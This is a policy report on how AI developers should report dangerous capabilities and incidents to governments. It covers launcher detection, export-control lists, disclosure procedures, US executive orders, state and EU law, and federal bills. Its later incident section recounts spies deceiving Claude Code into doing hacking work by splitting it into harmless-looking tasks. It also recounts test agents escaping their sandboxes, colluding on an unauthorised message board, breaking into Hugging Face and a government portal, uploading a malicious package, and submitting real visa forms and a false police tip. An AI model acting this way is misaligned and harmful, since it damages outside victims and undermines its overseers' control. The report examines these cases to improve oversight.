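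Finding some launchers is also much easier than finding them all. If a country has 100 launchers and a model has a 95% chance of finding each one, the model will miss five on average. If each search succeeds or fails independently, the chance of finding every launcher is about 0.6%. Even at 99% per launcher, it is 37%. If the country adds 500 convincing decoys, an attacker must hit 600 objects instead of 100 before any of them move.

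A developer could test for this skill without secret information by hiding ordinary lorries among other vehicles or under trees, photographing them from above and counting how many the model finds. A very good score would not prove that the model could find real launchers, but it would be a reason to ask officials to check.

### RAND's "wonder weapons" and the replies

Nuclear detection is one example of a larger fear that AI will suddenly give one country a decisive advantage. Jim Mitre of RAND, a US research organisation, described this possibility to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025, when he discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or exceeds people across most mental work. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, argues that AGI might produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim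 could no longer retaliate in kind.

Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a laboratory announced that its next model could match a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of people. In this scenario officials learn about the model from an announcement, which a reporting trigger should prevent. In a video summary of his testimony, Mitre also urged the government to look for possible wonder weapons itself, by letting military operators experiment with AI. Typical examples include a disarming cyberattack and a system that makes the whole battlefield visible, but as Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* points out, nobody can predict exactly what such a weapon would look like.

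The political scientist James Fearon replied to RAND's argument in RAND's own collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He doubts that a wonder weapon is likely enough to justify an arms race or a preventive attack. To disarm a nuclear rival, a country would need sensors, missiles, software and people to work together through thousands of uncertain steps, with no chance of a realistic rehearsal. The rival could use decoys, choose its movements at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or deliver a bomb by another route.

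Fearon also stresses the delay between having an idea and using it. If AGI invented a brilliant drone swarm, someone would still have to build the factories, settle the arguments about who pays, and train the troops. Mitre says in his testimony that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* rejects the assumption that a technical breakthrough amounts to adoption by a government.

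The two sides come closest to agreeing on this point, which matters for deciding what should trigger a report. A government has years to notice and respond to a capability that needs new factories, but one that works through software alone, such as hacking or image analysis, could be in use within days. Fearon accepts that a one-sided ability to disable an enemy's command networks could greatly strengthen conventional operations for a while. Early reports are therefore most justified for software that an armed force can use with its existing equipment.

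Beliefs about a weapon can be dangerous even if the weapon doesn't work. Karl Mueller, in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a government might attack because it fears a rival is about to gain a decisive capability. An exaggerated report from a developer could add to that fear, so a report on a military capability should state plainly what the tests did not establish.

### Why military triggers are rarer and vaguer

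Developers mostly test for abilities that customers want or that their own safety policies cover, and those policies rarely set a threshold for targeting or military planning.

Secrecy makes such a threshold hard to set, because a developer lacks the baseline needed to measure uplift. It can download many of the existing tools for cyberattacks, but it usually doesn't know how quickly a foreign army plans an air campaign or how well an intelligence agency already tracks launchers. Officials who do know can't freely tell it.

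Governments also have mixed motives. Almost every government wants to stop criminals from hacking hospitals, but better military planning mostly benefits states, including the developer's own. A defence ministry may want to buy the model more than it wants a warning about it, as the Pentagon's disputes with Anthropic over access suggest. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that leaders feel less urgency to control technologies with intangible harms and ambiguous uses, especially if controls would mean giving up a national advantage.

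Laws on AI often exclude defence. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private company. Because of the word "exclusively", a company can't escape the Act by selling an ordinary chatbot to an army as well as to the public. But the Act doesn't cover a version built only for a defence ministry, and that version may reveal the most about a model's military value.

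The exclusion also refers to AI systems, meaning finished products, and not to the general-purpose models inside them. The developer of a model on general sale in the EU still has to assess its large-scale risks. Under the EU's code of practice, developers must always consider four of these risks, and conventional military use isn't one of them. The four are loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

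### Export-control lists as a template

Export controls define military technology more precisely. Governments publish lists of goods with technical parameters, and a company compares its product with the relevant entry. For example, the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement between states, reserves its strictest controls for rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. An engineer can easily tell that the missile planned in Yemen would have more than six times that range, but no similar number exists for the model that helped write guidance code there.

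Officials could use the same method for a reporting rule without requiring a licence. They would publish a task, a test and a score, and developers would report any model that reached the score. For example, an entry on image analysis might cover any model that finds nine out of ten partly hidden lorries in commercial satellite images, with no more than one false alarm per 1,000 square kilometres, though officials would have to choose the actual numbers. Developers could run the test without knowing which military vehicles worry the government.

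The Wassenaar Arrangement and the EU's dual-use regulation cover some software but exempt software that is "generally available to the public", according to Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech*. A reporting rule should not copy this exemption. It makes sense for export licences, since a licence can't stop people from getting something they can already download. With the same exemption in a reporting rule, a developer that planned to publish a model's weights would not have to report the model.

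The other problem is that the lists mostly describe products, such as missiles, whose performance stays the same after they leave the factory. A model's score can double with better instructions, so each entry, like a cyber threshold, would need to specify the tools and the computing budget.

A published list can also reveal what a government fears. If officials set a precise score for finding one type of launcher, a rival might learn how well that launcher is hidden. Officials could instead publish tests that use civilian objects and keep the link to particular weapons secret.

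### Criteria for a military trigger

Five criteria would help officials decide what belongs on such a list.

- **Size of the advantage.** The capability should let an armed force do something important that it could not do before, or do it on a very different scale.
- **Who gains.** Help for hostile states or armed groups matters more than help that only the developer's own government can use.
- **Availability by other means.** A report adds little if specialised software, hired experts or open-weight models can already do the same work.
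- **Time to a countermeasure.** Early notice is worth most when defenders can respond, but need some time to do it.
- **Visibility to the developer.** A company can report only what it can learn from its tests, its customers or its monitoring.

Under the criterion on countermeasures, a longer delay doesn't always make early notice more valuable. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). Six weeks' notice is about 1% of those 11 years. Officials would still want to know that submarines had become easier to find, but the exact week would hardly matter. Six weeks' notice matters far more if the response is to move launchers more often, change codes or put out decoys, which might take a few months.

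Officials can judge the size of an advantage and the time needed to counter it better than developers can, so they should use those two criteria when they write the list. Developers can then check whether their model reaches a listed score and whether other tools already perform as well. A duty to report anything "militarily significant" would require companies to make judgements for which they lack the information.

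### Three test cases

The table applies the criteria to three imaginary models. The entries are judgements, and secret information could change some of them.

| Criterion | Plans logistics as well as staff officers | Speeds up drone software | Finds mobile launchers in commercial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the advantage | Modest for a well-staffed army | Large for a group without engineers | Potentially very large |
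| Who gains | Forces that already have transport and supplies | Small states and armed groups | States that can strike quickly |
| Other means | Staff officers and planning software | Hired programmers and other coding models | Intelligence agencies and specialised image software |
| Time to a countermeasure | No specific countermeasure | Probably months | Months for decoys, years for new weapons |
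| Visible to the developer | Partly | The skill, but rarely the purpose | Yes, if it runs the right test |
| Report? | No | Only above a listed score | Yes |

The logistics model could be very useful in a long war, and many such small improvements might eventually shift the balance between armies. But a large army already has staff officers to plan its supplies, and a militia without trucks could do little with a better delivery plan. Retailers and shipping companies would want the same model, so officials could buy it and test it themselves. It would become worth reporting if it did something no human staff could do, such as replanning the supply of an entire campaign within minutes of each attack.

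A developer should report a model's skill at writing drone software if people with no relevant training can use the model to produce working control software for a group of drones, and couldn't do so with the best open-weight model. Helping experienced programmers finish in five weeks instead of ten shouldn't count, because that is an ordinary gain in coding skill and every good coding model would trigger a report. A controlled trial on harmless drones in a simulator could distinguish the two cases. If a developer finds an armed group already using its model to build weapons, an incident trigger is more suitable, because the developer has evidence about a particular group and needn't wait for a trial.

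The case for reporting is strongest for the model that finds launchers. It works through software alone, the advantage could be large, and a country that hears early can change how it hides its weapons. The developer should report even if the model finds only some launchers, since partial success could matter in a conventional war and frighten a nuclear-armed government in a crisis. The report should include the miss rate and the number of false alarms, because a country could not rely on a model that finds 60% of launchers to carry out a disarming strike.

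The government that receives this report may not own the launchers in danger. The United States keeps its land-based nuclear missiles in silos at well-known locations, so a US agency would learn mainly that Russian or Chinese missiles had become easier to find. It might see that as an opportunity rather than a warning. But US mobile launchers for conventional missiles could be vulnerable to the same model, so the agency would also have reason to protect them before the capability spread.

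## What a capability report contains, who receives it and when

A developer that discovers its model can locate hidden missile launchers has to decide whom to tell, what to report and how soon. The most complete published procedure is *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* by O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), which draws on interviews with 66 experts from government, industry and research. It adapts a practice from computer security, in which someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and gives them time to fix it before publishing.

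### From finding to delivery

The process starts with a finder, who can be one of the developer's own testers, an outside company it has hired, a government evaluator or an independent researcher. A finder outside the developer tells both the developer and a coordinator, an office (preferably in government) that collects and sorts reports. The coordinator passes the important ones to defenders, who can act on them. Defenders include the developer itself, companies that rent out computing power, and agencies such as CISA.

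People who discover a capability may have good reasons not to report it. In 2024 the US government had no clear office to take voluntary reports, and no whistleblower law protected the many people at AI companies who had signed nondisclosure agreements. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a tester who prompts a model into revealing nuclear secrets might face criminal penalties. They want Congress to protect whistleblowers and shield companies from liability for what they report.

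The coordinator's main job is to decide how urgent each report is. O'Brien and colleagues suggest copying the system CISA uses for software flaws, which sorts them into categories such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act" by how easily attackers could automate an attack and how much harm it could do. Officials can tell from such a category what to do next, which they can't from a severity score out of ten. But they have to agree on what each category means, because one official might call a capability "high" if it could kill ten people, and another only if it could kill a thousand.

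To save time, the coordinator could give known reporters an electronic signature that marks their reports as a priority. An unknown researcher with an important finding could then end up at the back of the queue, so someone should at least skim the unsigned reports every day.

Each danger has its own working group of defenders, and the coordinator can send a report to the whole group at once. CISA would lead the cyber offence group, the health department the biological weapons group, and the National Nuclear Security Administration the nuclear weapons group. If a capability threatened hundreds of lives, the president and the National Security Council would hear about it too.

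The list of groups has two surprising gaps. The cyber group doesn't include the NSA, although two years later Trump's order gave the NSA's director the central decision. And no group covers conventional military capabilities, so none would clearly be responsible for a report on the launcher-finding model. Under the proposal, the coordinator handles reports that fit no group until it finds a better place for them. A government that wanted military reports would do better to set up a group led by the Defense Department from the start.

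O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an imaginary case. Partway through training, a developer finds that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA checks the result and alerts the National Security Council while the developer tightens its security. Agencies then use the model to find flaws in several sectors so the flaws can be patched. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little.

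The happy ending depends on defenders having that year, and on water companies and hospitals installing the patches. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months in cyber capability, which suggests that defenders would now have perhaps half a year.

### What the report should say

O'Brien and colleagues propose that each report identify the developer and the model, state how sensitive the information is, and list every dual-use test with its results. It would also describe current and planned safeguards, the computing power used in training, and where the chips are located. The report would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, because defenders don't need these details and thieves could use them to build a competing model.

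This is a good start, but the report should also cover elicitation. It should also list who has the model now and who will get it next, because nobody can plan a response without knowing this. The table shows a more complete set of fields for Heron, an invented model whose developer finished testing it on 1 March.

| Field | Entry for Heron |
|---|---|
| Capability | Broke into a simulated company network from outside and obtained an administrator's password without human help. Also found and exploited three new flaws in a popular mail server, which engineers confirmed. |
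| Test conditions | 9 successes in 40 attempts on a 60-machine network with automated security software but no security team. The previous model had no successes in 40. |
| Elicitation | 100 million tokens per attempt, with standard hacking tools. Results were still improving when the budget ran out. |
| Safeguards | Off during the test. With them on, the model refused 38 times out of 40 and failed the other two. |
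| Access | 220 employees and one outside testing company. Only the developer holds the weights. |
| Planned release | To 30 selected customers on 3 May. No date for a public release and no plan to publish the weights. |
| Confidence | High that the skill is real, with a true success rate of about 11 to 38% on this network. Low for networks with a security team. The outside testers agree. |

The full entry shows officials that Heron's skill in advanced cyber tests is new, that its 23% success rate is probably an underestimate, and that 220 people can already use the model. It also gives them a deadline, because 30 customers will have the model in nine weeks. If the developer had reported only the success rate, an official might reasonably have thought Heron was mediocre.

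The confidence field should record disagreements. O'Brien and colleagues noted that nobody had a clear way to settle a dispute between a developer and its hired evaluators over how serious a finding was. Such disputes can easily arise. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.3-Codex pointed towards a High rating, while Irregular's pointed against one. A report that gives both views lets officials investigate the difference and makes it harder for a company to hide an inconvenient opinion.

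The elicitation field should list the tools and the budget but not the exact prompts, which anyone who stole the report could reuse. Details of the three flaws in the mail server should go to the server's maker, not into the report.

Most of these fields work equally well for a military capability. For a model that finds launchers, for example, the developer would state in the confidence field that it had tested the model only on civilian lorries.

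A developer shouldn't wait until it has every detail before sending a report. Within days of the finding, it could send one page covering the capability, who has access, the planned release date and a rough level of confidence. The test details could follow a week or two later.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

No US federal rule currently requires a report like the one on Heron. The closest arrangement is section 3 of the June 2026 order, which lets developers volunteer access to the model itself.

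The White House gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capability and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model meets that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored.

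The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. The developer can also give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". It can help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

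The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release, which can come much later. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies in April 2026, and a public version called Fable followed by mid-June. If officials had been entitled to access only 30 days before the public release, they might have had to wait until May, when those companies had already been using the model for weeks. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave officials the model three days before its partners would still comply with the wording.

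Section 3 ends with a provision that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. That provision doesn't prohibit compulsory reporting, but the section doesn't make reporting compulsory.

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained that companies "can decline the program" but "can't decline the label", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The order's text supports him, although section 3 attaches no duty to the label. The NSA would struggle to label an unreleased model that its developer had not shared, so a company can largely avoid the label until the model has customers.

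An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days. Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want to endanger the US lead over China. His adviser David Sacks argued that the shorter period lets companies take part without delaying a release. Mythos Preview partly supports his argument, because a 30-day review would have fitted into the six weeks or more of internal use before the announcement, while a 90-day review might have delayed the release.

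### The August framework and CAISI's agreements

The administration finished the framework on schedule, according to a White House official quoted in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Officials went through it with companies on 4 August, and those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). Because the administration does not plan to publish it, outsiders don't know which models it covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners will be.

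Semafor reported before the meeting that the framework would probably mirror existing evaluations. This is plausible because the companies had already agreed to similar tests. The NSA seems to want more. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "we want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He didn't say which companies were taking part.

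CAISI conducts most of the evaluations already under way. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government evaluators test models before and after release (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). OpenAI and Anthropic made similar agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them (NewsGhana, *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*). By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

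Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Their agreements with CAISI allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. An Energy Department official could therefore see directly how a model behaves on a problem involving the power grid.

CAISI's tests can catch things a developer missed or left out of a report. But public descriptions of its agreements with developers mention testing and joint research, not a duty to report what the company finds by itself. If a developer discovers a new capability after CAISI finishes testing, the agreement may not require it to tell CAISI.

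### California and the European Union

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if they tell the office what it is. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also addresses internal use.

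The California duty is useful because it applies even to models the company never releases. But three months is a long time to wait for news of a serious hacking capability, and a state emergency office is an odd place to send it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it might not cover a model that made a foreign spy agency's hackers ten times faster.

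Maheshwari and colleagues propose a common format that would meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU's code of practice. They recommend that a company file a new report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, including its argument for why this is safe. Under their proposal, companies would report signs of an insider threat to regulators in confidence and leave them out of the public summary. Heron's 220 users would belong in such a report, since any of them might misuse the model before it had any customers.

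The European Union asks for notice earlier. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the test for systemic risk, or after the developer learns that it will. The law presumes that a model meets the test if training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Developers plan training runs in advance, so the notice can be due before anyone has tested the model's hacking ability.

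The Commission learns from that notice that a large model exists, but little about what it can do. Developers who have signed the code of practice also send the Commission's AI Office a more detailed model report when they put a model on the market. It covers the model's capabilities, the risks the developer examined and the measures taken against them. Unlike the report O'Brien and colleagues propose, it also includes a high-level description of the architecture and training data. A regulator may need this description to judge whether a company followed the rules, but a hospital trying to protect its network would have no use for it.

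### Four proposals for federal law

Four recent proposals would create federal duties in the United States. Three are bills in the House of Representatives, and the fourth is a draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress.

Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act would require the most from developers before release. According to MeriTalk, they would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, and do so again before deploying a substantially modified version. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release.

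The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, relies on incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could also restrict a model by emergency order, including its use inside the company, if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counts 11 co-sponsors from both parties.

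Anthropic's draft is more favorable to developers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, and only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure and incident reporting, possibly including California's. But it would require outside evaluators to report an imminent risk themselves, so the government would not have to rely entirely on the developer.

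The fourth proposal is the AI Incident Reporting Act, which the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 25 June 2026. Despite its name, it covers dangerous capabilities as well as security breaches and safety incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Commerce Department would decide which models the act applies to and set the reporting thresholds in consultation with developers. It would have 48 hours to report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders.

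| Proposal | What developers provide | Deadline | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Model access and test results, to the NSA | Before release, with 30 days for review and a possible 30 more | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations |
| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports, audits and safety assessments | Mostly after an incident | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order |
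| Anthropic's draft | Incident reports to Commerce and public reports on new models | 72 hours for evaluators who find an imminent risk | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Reports on capabilities, breaches and incidents, to Commerce | 7 days from discovery | No such power described |

None of these bills looks close to becoming law. In mid-November 2026, the American AI Security Act was before two House committees, a week after its introduction, and Crowell & Moring still described the FRONTIER Act as a bill gathering sponsors. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its current term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

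The next Congress will have Democratic majorities and a Republican president. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects more proposals on the safety of frontier models but won't predict which could pass. A policy framework by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, is worth watching because it would require developers to promptly report dangerous cyber capabilities, among other things.

### Who should receive the report

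In May 2026 the Washington Post reported that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over which of them should evaluate models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The June order settled the question for cyber largely in the NSA's favour. Three of the four proposals would instead give Commerce the leading role, and the fourth, the American AI Security Act, would still have Commerce write the rules.

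The NSA has the strongest technical case for receiving reports. Its staff know how real intrusions work and can compare a test result with secret information about foreign hackers. But the agency breaks into computers as well as defending them, so a company may not trust it with a report.

Two offices in the Commerce Department could receive the reports. CAISI already tests the models, and companies have less to fear from it because it belongs to NIST, which isn't a regulator. The Bureau of Industry and Security collected reports under Biden, which is why Kraprayoon and colleagues chose it. But the bureau also administers export controls, which the Trump administration imposed on Fable in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). A developer might now hesitate to send the bureau an alarming test result.

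CISA knows the companies that run power grids and hospitals better than the other offices do, but it has less experience testing frontier models. The clearinghouse in Trump's order cannot replace any of these offices, because it deals with software flaws rather than the models that find them.

Developers should probably report to CAISI, which would have to forward every cyber report to the NSA and CISA within a day and every military report to the Defense Department. Developers would then have one contact and one form to fill in, which are the main advantages O'Brien and colleagues see in a central coordinator. Reports could be delayed if CAISI were short of staff, so developers should also be free to call another agency directly in an emergency.

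### When the report is due

Governments could ask for notice when training starts, when a developer begins to use a model internally, or shortly before release. Notice at the start of training gives officials time to prepare tests, but the developer doesn't yet know what the model can do. Shortly before release, the developer knows a great deal about the model, but its employees may already have been using it for months.

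The start of internal use is a better basis for a reporting deadline than release. For Mythos Preview, a report due on the first day of internal use would have arrived at least 12 days earlier than one due 30 days before the announcement. A deadline based on internal use would also cover a company that keeps its best model for itself, which a deadline based on release might never do.

A deadline that runs from discovery works even better, because a capability can appear at any stage. The table shows when officials would hear about Heron under different rules, assuming its developer found the capability on 1 March and waited as long as the rules allowed.

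| Rule | What officials would get | When |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Model access, if the developer volunteers | From 3 April at the earliest for the 30-day access, or never |
| SB 53, on a quarterly schedule | A summary of any assessment of internal use | By 1 June |
| EU code of practice | A model report | 3 May, if any of the customers are in the EU |
| American AI Security Act | Model access and test results | 3 April, or 4 March to allow for an extended review |
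| AI Incident Reporting Act | A written report | 8 March |

The table omits the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft because neither, as described, sets a deadline for a developer to report a dangerous capability it discovers in its own tests. Officials might not learn of the capability until an incident, an audit or, under Anthropic's draft, a warning from an outside evaluator.

Moran's seven-day limit is reasonable for a first notice, since a one-page message doesn't take long to write. But a rule based on discovery may miss a capability that grows so gradually that no single test result seems worth reporting. Several experts interviewed by O'Brien and colleagues warned about this. A short summary every three months, as in California, would catch such slow growth. The developer should also update its report before release, because both the model and the plans for it may have changed.

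### Voluntary or compulsory

Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck argues in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that a voluntary model review is the most an administration can do without Congress, because existing security laws offer no obvious basis for forcing a company to hand over a model.

He may be right about models, but forcing a company to answer questions is different. Biden did that under the Defense Production Act, which still exists. O'Brien and colleagues thought even this was legally risky, because earlier governments had used the power only for limited surveys of the defence industry, not for permanent, complicated reporting. A president who wanted compulsory reports without a new law would be safer with a short questionnaire about a few specific capabilities.

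Developers can also face pressure to take part in a voluntary system. The administration controlled exports of Fable and told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, according to SiliconANGLE. A developer that refuses to take part might expect similar treatment. But officials can put pressure on a company only if they know there is something to ask about, so the pressure is least effective for a model that nobody outside the company has heard of.

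The case for requiring a written report is much stronger than the case for requiring access to the model. A developer can write up its existing test results in a few days and keep control of the model. Providing access with the safeguards off takes more work and creates another place from which someone could steal or misuse the model. Congress could therefore require the report and leave most testing to agreements like CAISI's, while letting the government demand access when a report is alarming or inconsistent.

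## When an attack or intrusion has to be reported

An incident report is often more urgent than a capability report, because the victims may still be losing data while the developer decides whether to tell anyone. A report can be called for when people use a model to attack somebody, or when an AI agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to access. Developers learn about these two kinds of incident in different ways, and some of the newest rules cover only the second.

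### People who attack with a model's help

The best-known case is a campaign by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, describes attacks, a handful of them successful, on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

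The group connected Claude Code to ordinary hacking tools. They told the model they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scanning to exploitation or to decide which data to take.

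Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published an account about two months after detecting the activity. The account doesn't name the authorities or give the date they were first told, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have met a 72-hour deadline. Such a deadline would have expired about a week before the investigation ended.

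Many security specialists doubted the story. The researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as network addresses) that let other defenders check for the same intruder. Others thought the company had exaggerated the model's independence, since the attackers relied on common open-source tools. Anthropic first claimed that the attack made thousands of requests per second, then had to correct this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic itself reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery.

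These are good reasons to distrust the 80 to 90% figure, which nobody outside Anthropic can check. But they are weaker reasons to doubt that the campaign happened, because Anthropic had little to gain from inventing a story in which its product helped spies. A confidential report to government could have included the missing technical traces, and officials could have compared them with what they knew about Chinese intruders.

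In what is probably the strongest public case from 2026, Russian-speaking spies used AI agents against Ukrainian government organisations. Anthropic described that operation in much more detail, including how the agents rebuilt malware that security software had detected. But this account, too, comes from the company whose model the spies used.

When an attacker uses an AI model, the developer sees the prompts but may not know whether the attack worked, while the victim sees the intrusion but usually can't tell whether a model helped. A government therefore needs reports from both. In November 2026, Trump's AI task force discussed how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). A bank or power company could report the intrusion promptly and add any evidence of AI involvement later, since waiting for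 proof would delay the report.

If developers had to report every misuse, they would file a huge number of reports, because criminals constantly try to get models to write phishing emails and simple malware. A narrower rule would require a report when the model did a substantial part of the work in an attack and either the attackers appear to work for a state or the target is a government body or critical infrastructure. The attacks by GTG-1002 and the Russian-speaking spies would both qualify. The developer shouldn't have to prove who the attackers are, because that can take months and intelligence agencies are better at it.

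### Models that break in by themselves

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out advanced attacks. The models used a previously unknown flaw to escape their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, according to Fortune (2026). METR investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how they would be scored.

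The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three in which the model had broken into real organisations. The company published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which encouraged other developers to make similar reviews.

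A misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* But Anthropic later found that Claude also tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet and was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The company was most concerned by Claude Mythos 5, which went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. A security company's system and 14 others installed the package.

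On 18 June, before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that pays Australians' health and welfare benefits. It also reached three other systems. OpenAI learned of this in August but didn't tell the Australian government until September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a report in The Guardian. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the privacy consequences minor, and the available evidence suggested that the agent had not obtained citizens' personal data. His government still accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, including one to consider a legal duty to report AI security incidents within a fixed time.

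The events Anthropic disclosed next, in October, did less harm, but there was more confusion about what to call them. A model that was supposed to fill in a practice version of a US government form couldn't load it, so it found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that. It filed one visa application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the model didn't compromise any department systems, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

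Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, came across a website that collects tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. On 18 July it submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. A spam filter caught the message before any detective read it. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* notes that the model's instructions ruled out creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but didn't explicitly forbid submitting forms. Anthropic said the October cases had minimal real-world impact.

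That seems fair for the cases it described, but the public record is probably incomplete. The TechRadar article, written by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. His own tally is above 80, but it is only a rough guide because he sells security services and doesn't list the cases. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* also reports that companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

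### The rules and their deadlines

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". The law recognises four kinds:

- someone steals, changes or gets into a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, actually causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
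- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour

The developer has 15 days from discovery to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

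New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it close to California's law, and the act covers much the same incidents. But developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred.

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to send a first report about a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. This is sensible because the developer can report early, before it understands what happened.

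| Rule | What to report | Deadline for first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
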